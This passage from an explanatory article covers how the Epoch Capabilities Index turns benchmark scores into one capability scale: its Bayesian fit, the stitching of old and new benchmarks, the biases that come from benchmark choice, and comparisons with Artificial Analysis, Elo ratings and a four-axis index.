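The two anchor models also appear in Ho and colleagues' results, so their units can be converted into ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 in the paper and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65. The gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, which makes one unit worth about 24 points:

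ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81).

The table compares the converted values with those Epoch AI published in September 2026, by which time it had tested many more models.

| Model | Paper's units | Converted to ECI points | ECI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 (anchor) | 130 (anchor) |
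| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 (anchor) | 150 (anchor) |

Ho and colleagues list 17 notable models. For the 15 that are not anchors, the two values differ by at most 2.3 points, or about two months of progress at the recent pace, so nearly a year of new data changed the spacing between these models very little.

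The conversion is approximate, partly because the GPT-5 anchors may not match. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, GPT-5 scores 150 at its medium setting, whereas the paper lists the high setting. If the medium setting were 0.05 units lower, one unit would equal about 25 points.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. Slopes shrink in the conversion because an ECI point is smaller than a unit. WinoGrande's slope of 1 per unit becomes roughly 0.04 per ECI point, half of WeirdML's.

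### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a new way of fitting the index in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. They say Epoch made the change because the uncertainty estimates are better justified and the index can now compare models directly.

A least-squares fit gives a single best value for each parameter, so researchers must estimate the uncertainty separately. Ho and colleagues set their error bars by changing one model's capability until the fit's total error rose by 5%. The bars show how sensitive the fit is to the capability estimate, but they don't give the probability that the true value lies within them.

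A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called a prior, and uses the scores to narrow it down. The result is a probability distribution over all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI keeps the index equation and still uses no dates or compute. It mainly changes how it treats errors in the scores.

**Noise.** Under least squares, a prediction that is five percentage points off counts equally wherever it falls on the curve. The Bayesian version draws each score from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and s is the noise level of the benchmark, the standard deviation is

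2s√(μ(1 − μ)).

With s = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 4.4 at 95% and 2.0 at 99%. A five-point miss is unremarkable in the middle of the curve but fairly surprising near the top. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first raises any score below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9%.

Epoch AI's noise formula makes high scores more informative than they would be with constant noise. *A benchmark is a sensor* works out a simplified version with constant noise, where a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, plus or minus 4. The uncertainty grows more than fivefold because the curve is so flat near the top. With Epoch AI's formula, the noise shrinks near the top, so the same change in score would multiply the uncertainty by only about 2.3.

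That gain depends on the curve being accurate near the top. If faulty questions cap a benchmark's scores at 90%, a model with an expected score of 99% falls nine points short, which is 4.5 standard deviations when s = 0.1. To account for the miss, the fit may overestimate the benchmark's difficulty or noise. Least squares has the same problem, but it does not treat a miss near the top as especially unlikely. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes adding a ceiling for each benchmark so that saturation does not register as extreme difficulty.

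Each benchmark has its own noise level s, and noisier benchmarks have less influence. At a score of 50%, a single result estimates a model's capability with a standard deviation of about 4s/α points. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML both had a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 1.9 points for ARC-AGI and 5 for WeirdML. With a noise level of 0.04 instead, WeirdML would be about as informative as ARC-AGI.

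These noise levels include more than sampling error. A noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior, matches the sampling error of a test with only 25 questions. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, most of that noise would have to come from other sources, such as differences in test conditions or models that are unusually strong in one subject.

Before converting to ECI points, Epoch AI gives every capability and difficulty a uniform prior from −50 to 50. It fixes the zero point and unit during the fit by making the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes multiply to one. It also estimates from the data how much slopes and noise levels typically vary across benchmarks. A benchmark with few results then gets a slope closer to the typical one, unless its scores are strong evidence for a different slope. This should make implausibly steep curves, like the one drawn through two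 small GPT-5 models, less common.

To qualify for the index, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. The paper required results on at least four benchmarks but did not set a range. The difference matters most at the frontier, where models have saturated many of the older tests. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count towards the four. Epoch AI therefore needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks to keep new frontier models in the index.

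**Credible intervals.** The software draws thousands of plausible combinations of parameter values. Epoch AI rescales each combination so that the anchor models score 130 and 150, then reports each model's average across the draws as its capability score. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these draws. Under the fitted statistical model, the capability has a 90% probability of lying in that range.

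Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed in every draw. The other intervals describe a model's position relative to those two anchors, so they tend to widen with distance from them. The 90% intervals that Epoch AI published in September 2026, before the announcement, show the same pattern. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 with an interval 2.3 points wide, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 with an interval of 6.4 points, and the early LLaMA-7B scored 96.0 with an interval of almost 18 points.

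Comparing two models by checking whether their intervals overlap can be misleading, because their errors may be correlated. If the hardest benchmarks are more difficult than the index estimated, all the models with good scores on them would move up together, and the gap between any two might barely change. If two models each have a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors are independent, a 2-point lead gives the higher one a 76% probability of being better. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the probability is 94%. A Bayesian fit accounts for this correlation when an analyst counts the share of draws in which one model beats the other.

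The intervals still depend on the assumptions behind the fit. They do not account for the possibility that one number is a poor summary of a model's abilities, or that a logistic curve is wrong for some benchmarks. They also do not show how the score would change with a different collection of benchmarks.

### Benchmark averages instead of single questions

True item response theory uses each student's result on each question, but the Epoch Capabilities Index uses only a model's average score on each benchmark. For MMLU, about 16,000 right or wrong answers become a single percentage. Ho and colleagues used averages because they are often available for benchmarks that have no question-level results. This let them include far more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier applications of item response theory to language models. They needed that range to build such a long record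 of progress.

One weakness of the index is that it depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If a developer split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and published a score for each, Ho and colleagues' method would give those questions roughly twice the weight. Models that were good at that type of question would rise, even though the evidence was the same. The Bayesian version has the same weakness because it counts each benchmark score as a separate observation. Its intervals could even narrow after the split, because it would count one model's unusual strength in that subject as two independent pieces of evidence.

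The slope also means something different for a benchmark than for an exam question. A shallow slope on an exam question usually means that the question is poor at telling strong students from weak ones. A benchmark's slope also reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty, so it can be shallow even if every question separates strong models from weak ones well. Suppose that each question has a slope of 0.5 per ECI point. If the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of 5 points, the benchmark has a slope of about 0.29. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the slope is only about 0.09. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 is therefore not evidence that its questions are bad.

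Averages also don't show which questions each model got right. Two models that both score 50% might solve the same half of a benchmark or opposite halves, and the index is the same either way. With question-level results, an analyst could look for questions that weak models answer correctly and strong models get wrong, which often points to an error in the answer key. Ho and colleagues consider question-level data a promising next step, but developers and evaluators would have to publish much more detailed results than most do now.

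## How shared test results link old benchmarks to new ones

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are too far apart in capability for any single benchmark to compare them. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead compares them using models released in between, which were tested on both older and newer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this stitching. When the same models have results on several benchmarks, those results show how difficult the benchmarks are relative to one another.

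### A chain of three models

Suppose that an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and that three models have the following scores.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | – |
| Model 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Model 3 | – | 50% |

Model 1 scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model 2 scores 90% on the easy test, and the logit of 90% is 2.20, so its capability is 2.20 units above that test's difficulty. It scores 10% on the hard test, and the logit of 10% is −2.20, so the hard test's difficulty is 2.20 units above model 2's capability. Model 3 scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model 3 is therefore 4.39 units above model 1, even though the two share no test. By the index equation, model 3 should score 98.8% on the easy test and model 1 should score 1.2% on the hard one.

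The comparison depends on model 2's scores. If model 2 had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the gap between models 1 and 3 would be 0.75 larger, even with their own scores unchanged. The slopes matter even more. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, model 2's score of 10% would place it 4.39 units below the test instead of 2.20, and the total gap would be 6.59.

One linking model is not enough to estimate the slopes, because it has only one score on each test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini (medium) scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. If both tests had a slope of 1, these scores would make FrontierMath 2.7 units harder. GPT-5 (high) scored 91% and 27%, which would make it 3.3 units harder. The two estimates match if OTIS Mock AIME keeps a slope of 1 and FrontierMath has a slope of 0.43, which makes FrontierMath 4.6 units harder. But the slope can be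 adjusted to make any two models match, so testing the result requires a third model. The index fits all such links at once, which gives many routes between most pairs of models and shows which routes give conflicting results.

### Weak links and long chains

A score near 50% gives a much more precise estimate of a model's ability than a score near 0% or 100%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the information a single question provides about a model's ability as α²p(1−p), where α is the question's slope and p is the chance of a right answer. The table applies this formula to a test of 100 equally difficult questions with a slope of 1. The last column shows the standard error of the estimated gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

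| Score | Information relative to a score of 50% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 80% or 20% | 64% | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 36% | 0.33 |
| 95% or 5% | 19% | 0.46 |
| 99% or 1% | 4% | 1.01 |

In the three-model chain, the errors in the four scores combine to a standard error of 0.55, so the true gap could easily be 3.5 or 5 rather than the estimated 4.39. This standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions the benchmarks include. Wrong answer keys add further error, which is largest for scores near the top of a benchmark's range.

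The chain can be extended by adding a new model for each link, one that scores 90% on one test and 10% on the next. Each link adds 4.39 units of distance, with a standard error of 0.47. Independent errors partly cancel, so after ten links the standard error is 1.5 on a distance of 44, or 3% of the total, compared with 11% for a single link. Using fewer, longer links increases the error. Models that score 99% on one test and 1% on the next would cover the same distance in about five links, but with a standard error of 3.1.

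Random errors are therefore a modest problem for the average rate of progress over many years. Errors in the same direction are more serious because they don't cancel. If every link is 10% too long, so is the whole chain, and the trend is 10% too steep. A mistake in a single link instead moves every model beyond it up or down by the same amount, which can look like a sudden jump in AI progress around the time evaluators moved from one generation of tests to the next.

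### How thin the real links are

Only about a fifth of Ho and colleagues' table is filled. If the scores were scattered at random, two benchmarks would have scores for about seven of the same models on average.

Evaluators rarely run old benchmarks on new models, as the missing GSM8K results since September 2024 show, so an old test and a recent one may share no models at all. Filling these gaps now would be of limited help. Astra, for example, would probably score close to 100% on GSM8K, which would reveal very little about how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure. The models that best link two tests came out when the older test was not quite saturated and the newer one was just becoming solvable. If nobody ran both tests on those models at the time, evaluators need to do so while the models are still available.

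Some of the best links come from benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself. Ho and colleagues list five, run largely on the same models: MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software bugs), OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. The five came out between 2021 and 2025, so they span several generations of models. Three are mathematics tests, so much of the best evidence on the distance between older and newer benchmarks comes from one subject. For many of the older benchmarks, Epoch AI relies on scores that developers published with their models.

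Outside data can have few models in common with an index's benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried to compare each of their 38 benchmarks with the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Twenty of the benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few for a comparison. Anthropic's own version of the index has the same problem, because its internal tests have so few links to public ones that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

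Having few shared results between benchmarks does not appear to have distorted Ho and colleagues' overall results. When they included models with fewer test results, most estimates stayed similar, but more models received implausibly high or low estimates. Their simulations are weaker evidence, because the simulated benchmarks are better linked than the real ones. Each simulated model is tested on a random quarter of all the benchmarks, regardless of their age, and only scores between 5% and 95% count.

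Benchmarks can be linked better with little extra testing. Krumdick and colleagues built a complete table of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used it to choose the most informative questions for each new model, based on its previous answers. After 16 answers, they could predict a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below seven percentage points. Favouring questions with short prompts and answers cut the amount of text needed for that accuracy by 85%.

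An evaluator could use the same approach to give each new model a small set of linking questions of the right difficulty. The question pool must include such questions, but most questions in saturated benchmarks are too easy. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

### Why new benchmarks look harder than they are

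When every model scores zero on a new benchmark, the results only show that the benchmark is hard. With a slope of 1, a model 7 units below the benchmark's difficulty should score 0.09%, and a model 12 units below should score 0.0006%. Both predictions fit a score of zero almost perfectly, so the scores set a lower limit on the difficulty but barely constrain how much higher it could be.

The first successes on a benchmark are not enough to determine its difficulty, because the fit must also estimate the slope. Suppose that model A has a capability of 0 and solves two of 200 problems. Model B has a capability of 1 and should solve four. The table shows the estimated difficulty if B solves three or five instead.

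| Problems B solves | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 4.9 |

Missing one more problem through bad luck raises the estimate by 4.7 units, while solving one more through good luck lowers it by only 1.6. These errors are equally likely, so the estimate is too high on average, at about 7.6 instead of 6.5. If B solved only two problems, like A, the estimated slope would be zero and the difficulty could not be determined.

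Ho and colleagues suspect this bias in their newest benchmarks but do not measure it. With Epoch AI's minimum score of 0.1%, a result of zero corresponds to a gap of 6.9 units on a slope of 1. The minimum keeps the estimated gap finite, but the estimate may still be too large for a short test. A model that can solve 5% of problems like those on a 40-problem benchmark has a 13% chance of solving none of them, and its real gap would be only 2.9 units. The noise term in Epoch's equation allows for some of this error.

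Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty does little harm while all models score near zero on it, because such scores barely affect the capability estimates. Once a few frontier models start to do well, the overestimate can inflate their capability scores and make the latest part of the trend look too steep until more models' scores fill in the curve. The frontier models' results on other benchmarks limit this effect. The fit can also underestimate the difficulty of an old benchmark if nearly all the available scores on it are close to 100%.

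### When the test changes but its name does not

A benchmark can link two models only if both were run on the same test. In practice, a benchmark's prompts, time limits, supporting software and even questions change while its name stays the same.

SciCode is a test of scientific programming. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, raised the time limit for checking each SciCode program from 60 seconds to 300. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that slow but correct code no longer counted as wrong after the change. The company also regraded its results. Without this, an index that combined old scores with new ones would have credited the later models with an improvement that came from the grader.

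Suppose better tools raise a new model's score from 50% to 60%, but nobody retests the older models with those tools. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, the difference equals about four ECI points, or more than three months of progress at the frontier. Larger errors are possible. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses, a gap of 6.4 logits, which is more than the whole distance between models 1 and 3 in the chain.

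These changes often favour newer models. For example, on the earlier "Hard" version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis gave models at most 100 rounds of action and a million tokens of input. Version 2.1 allowed 250 rounds and had no token limit. The company found that its limits mainly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, so the change may have had little effect on scores. Still, if most such changes raise scores, the errors will accumulate along the chain instead of cancelling.

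Ho and colleagues faced this problem with their outside scores. They left out systems built specifically for one benchmark, and when a model had several results, they used the highest. Using the highest result is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but it favours models tested in many ways, since the highest of five scores tends to be higher than a single score.

The safest solution is to treat each version of a benchmark as a separate benchmark and run several models on both. This costs money and replaces one well-connected benchmark with two that have fewer results each. Epoch AI's list of remaining work includes software for making scores properly comparable.

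### School tests across grades

Education researchers who measure pupils' progress from one grade to the next give neighbouring grades different tests that share some questions, and use those questions to put both tests on one scale. Because they plan the overlap in advance, they can avoid weak links by choosing shared questions that are neither too easy for the older pupils nor too hard for the younger ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead relies on shared test-takers, the AI models that have been run on more than one benchmark.

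The method assumes that a shared question measures the same skill in both grades. But a fractions problem may require real reasoning from a nine-year-old and only a memorised procedure from an eleven-year-old, which would make the older child's general progress look larger than it is. This problem is worse with AI models because developers may train on old questions once they are public, so a good set of linking questions for AI would have to stay private.

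### A weighted average with replaceable tests

To compute its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and takes a weighted average of the results, without estimating difficulties. This avoids missing scores and most inconsistencies in test conditions, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the average levels off as the tests saturate, so the company has to keep replacing them, and each replacement changes the scale.

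The Decoder reported that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index replaced three older tests in January 2026 and that the highest score fell from 73 to 50. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1. The next version dropped GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as saturated, and added two harder tests. By version 4.3, in September, Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 at 51, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Astra's score is ten points lower than Opus 5's August score, but two points higher than Opus 5's score on the same version.

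An analyst could link the versions through models that have scores on both, much as stitching does, but would have to choose how to convert the scores. Opus 5 scored 12 points, or 19%, lower on the newer version. A model with 30 points on the older version would get 18 on the newer one if the analyst subtracts 12 points, or about 24 if they subtract 19%. The analyst would need scores from more shared models to tell which is closer, and the actual relationship may not be as simple as either.

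Even within one version, averaging treats a percentage point as the same amount of progress anywhere on a test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this difference accounts for about two of the six index points between them. A rise from 90% to 99% on the same test would add less than half as much to the index. On a logistic curve, though, it would represent about three times as large a gain in capability. The weights also reflect a judgement about what matters. Artificial Analysis gave agent tasks 34% of the index in June 2026 and 30% in September.

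### Elo ratings from head-to-head votes

Elo ratings, which chess players use, need no fixed test. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The expected share of wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

This is a one-parameter logistic model in which other models take the place of the questions. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to winning about 91% of the time. Two models can be linked through a third even if they were never compared directly. If model 2 beats model 1 in 90% of votes, and model 3 beats model 2 equally often, each lead is 382 points, and model 3 should win 98.8% of votes against model 1. Very lopsided contests also make weak links, for the same reason that very high or low scores do.

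Elo-style ratings, which are based on votes between two models' answers, have no maximum score, and stronger models keep joining the comparison, so the ratings do not saturate as benchmarks do. Comparing them over time relies on voters keeping similar preferences and asking similar kinds of questions. If both models answer a question perfectly, the vote can only reflect style or length, and a large difference in capability may not show up. Ho and colleagues point out that this approach also needs a continuing supply of votes, while stitching uses existing results, and that the ratings do not show how difficult any benchmark is. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests out of its index because their scores do not lie between 0 and 1.

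Artificial Analysis avoids that problem by converting the ratings to percentages. On AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, it subtracts 500 from a model's Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. Three AI models share the work of judging which submission is better. The company replaced some of these judges in September 2026 and soon afterwards changed the formula it uses to fit the ratings so that it accounts for differences in the judges' reliability. The new formula left the ranking largely the same but shifted the ratings, so rating gaps from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

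## How the choice of benchmarks shapes the index

Stitching places every model on one scale, which assumes that one number describes a model well enough. This assumption is strict because the index equation gives every benchmark a positive slope, so a model with a higher capability score should beat a model with a lower one on every benchmark, apart from noise. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, no pair of capability scores can reproduce both results. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which benchmarks are in the collection.

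Suppose model A performs like a typical model with a capability of 150 on mathematics tests and 140 on programming tests, while model B performs like one with 140 on mathematics and 150 on programming. If all the tests have the same slope and both models score near the middle of the range, each model's fitted capability is close to the average of its capabilities on the individual tests. With three mathematics tests and one programming test, A gets 147.5 and B gets 142.5. With one mathematics test and three programming tests, B leads by the same five points, or about four months of progress at the frontier.

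It is harder to spot when models consistently improve faster in one subject than in another. If their logits rise twice as fast on mathematics tests as on programming tests, year after year, the fit can give the mathematics tests slopes twice as steep. One number per model then predicts both sets of scores perfectly. A good fit is therefore evidence that abilities have risen together, but they may have risen at different speeds.

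### General capability and "Claudiness"

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, general intelligence. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether one number can describe a person's mental ability. Principal component analysis is a common way to check how much of the variation in a table of scores one factor can account for.

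A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores. The first component uses the weights that spread the test-takers out the most. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. Each later component is chosen the same way but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If 20 tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 5% of the variance. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the first component would account for 52.5% and each of the others for 2.5%. On human mental tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%.

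In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the scores behind the index. He kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with weighted averages from five similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, so it resembles a plain average. At least seven of those twelve benchmarks test mathematics or programming, so "general capability" here leans towards those two subjects.

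The second component was much smaller, and only marginally larger than the components Burnham got from random data of the same shape. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
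| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |

A model ranks high on this component if it is good at using computers and bad at vision and hard mathematics, compared with other models of similar overall capability. When Burnham showed a colleague the weights, the colleague said the component was Claude. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, ranging from the small GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.

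Burnham filled gaps in the table with averages from similar models, which may have enlarged the first component. These averages reproduce what the similar models have in common and leave out whatever is distinctive about the model whose score is missing. Ho and colleagues also found evidence of the Claude pattern, using much the same data without filling the gaps. Their single number underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models on GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photograph. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

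One component accounts for half the variance in benchmark scores, but this does not explain why the scores move together. Burnham describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data better evidence, although such training might carry over to other tasks.

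This difference affects whether the index can be read as a measure of general progress. In a deep world, a rising index is good evidence of improvement at tasks that nobody has tested, but in a contingent world, the index could rise while an ability that no developer is working on doesn't improve.

Researchers disagree on how many abilities language models have. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with Ilic (2023), who found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to develop tests broad enough to cover most aspects of human intelligence.

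### Four abilities instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab built its four-axis index to compare models with people, which a single number cannot do. Average people score 60% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the best AI score was 3.0% in May 2025. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people from other fields score 22%, slightly worse than random guessing, and the best model in the lab's data scores 95%. For its own one-number index, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

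Its four-axis version, from September 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. In effect, the expected score is

score = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where g is the guessing floor, d the bar that the weighted abilities must clear, and a₁ to a₄ say how much each ability counts on that benchmark. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark gives two abilities a weight of 1 each, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 should do as well as a model with 1 and 1. That is questionable for tasks that require several skills at once, but the version in which every skill is necessary did not converge on an answer.

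Only 6% of the lab's table is filled, or about six scores per test-taker, so many combinations of abilities and weights fitted equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members, but the runs still disagreed. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers also assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones.

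| Axis | Benchmarks that define it best | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA subsets, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
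| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody ran the defining tests on recent models |

To compare the four-axis and one-axis versions, the researchers estimated the probability each would assign to each score if that score were left out of the fit, then added up the logarithms. The four-axis total was higher by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. The extra assumptions contributed only about 107 of that, so most of the gain comes from the additional axes. The gain would probably be smaller in a comparison on AI models alone. The one-axis version here had to fit people and models together on all the benchmarks, including the eight that the lab normally excludes from a single scale because people find them so easy.

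Even with all the assumptions in place, four of the ten runs converged on a different solution from the other six. It had the same axes and fit the scores equally well, but it placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, and it moved 18 small or old models. As a result, the best models have probably passed average people on fluid intelligence in six runs but not in the other four. The positions of the frontier models relative to one another hardly changed, so the lab's comparisons between those models are more reliable than its comparisons with people.

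### Fitting the trend on different subsets

Measuring capability on more axes would take more data than anyone has collected, so most analysts keep the single number and check how much it depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is roughly 10 to 15 ECI points a year. Over three years, the difference between its two ends adds up to more than a year of progress at the median rate.

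This check can help show whether two or three odd benchmarks produce the trend, but it is much weaker at detecting a bias that the whole collection shares. If nine-tenths of the tests have answers that a computer can verify, about nine-tenths of a typical random subset will too, and the estimated rate will look stable regardless of how fast models improve at tasks without such answers.

To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it, which was true of 26 of the 41 benchmarks on their list. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on these benchmarks than on the others. Because the units depend on an anchor benchmark, and no benchmark belongs to both groups, the researchers repeated the comparison with about 20 different anchors, adding each one to both groups.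 The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the gap was not statistically significant with any anchor.

A developer can report a score on a test it didn't train for, or train for a type of task and report only some of the tests of it. WeirdML counts as unreported, for example, but any developer that trains its models for programming in general will also raise their WeirdML scores. The comparison is therefore much better at detecting training for particular tests than a general focus on popular subjects. If every model were overestimated by 0.12 units, the slope of the trend would not change. The slope would be too steep only if the overestimate had grown over time.

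Gaming may distort comparisons between developers more than it distorts the trend. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models lag behind. Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI reduces that problem by running its own tests and using results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model does well.

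### Counting the same evidence twice

The index has no explicit weights, but decisions about what counts as a separate benchmark can change how much weight each subject gets. Model A, for example, has a capability of 150 in mathematics and 140 in programming. With one test of each, its fitted capability is about 145. If the creator of the mathematics test publishes it as two separate benchmarks, the estimate rises to 146.7, and with four it rises to 148.

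Real collections contain such splits. Burnham's analysis includes FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 separately. The four-axis index uses GPQA Diamond as well as its biology and chemistry questions, so some answers count twice. Separating parts that differ greatly in difficulty is useful because Tier 4, for example, can distinguish between models that have saturated the easier tiers. But a subject with many published tests then has more influence on the index than a subject with one.

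Slopes and noise levels also act as weights. In the Bayesian version of the index, a benchmark with twice the noise has about a quarter of the influence on a model's score, other things being equal. The fit estimates a benchmark's noise from how badly a single capability score per model predicts its results, so a test of an unrelated skill looks noisy and loses influence even if it measures that skill precisely. If most of the benchmarks test mathematics and programming, those subjects largely determine which results count as signal rather than noise. This weighting reduces the influence of careless or faulty tests, but it also makes the collection look more one-dimensional than the models are. It is one reason Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores.

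Ho and colleagues suggest that users select benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust or need most. This makes the choice explicit, but a hospital and a software company would choose differently and get different trends.

### Which benchmarks exist at all

Benchmark designers want tests that current models fail. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it wants the ones it runs itself to be easy to run. Tests with definite answers are much easier to run than tests that need an expert to read every response. Mathematics problems have numerical answers and programs can be checked by running them, so both subjects are well represented. Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning and falls far short of covering all economically useful work. It contains one test of creative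 writing and one of cybersecurity.

*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the models influence which benchmarks get built. This can have a large effect on scores when designers filter out the problems a current model solves. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate problems, a model has an even chance of solving each one on any attempt, and the designer keeps the roughly 500 it fails. The model's recorded score is 0%, but it would score about 50% if it tried again, and so would another model of the same ability. Real models fail more consistently than this, so the actual effect is smaller, but it still makes the next generation of models look better than it is. Including results from unfiltered benchmarks in the index limits this distortion.

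Selection continues after a benchmark is released, because evaluators drop saturated benchmarks and scores of zero hardly affect the capability estimates. Most of the information in the index therefore comes from benchmarks on which scores are currently changing. If models never learned a certain kind of task, its benchmark would rank at the top of the difficulty scale, and the trend line would look the same as without it.

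Burnham proposes testing how general the main component is with a benchmark on an unusual task that developers have not trained for. This is hard because outsiders do not know what the training data contains, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when top models do badly on them.

### An index of hacking ability

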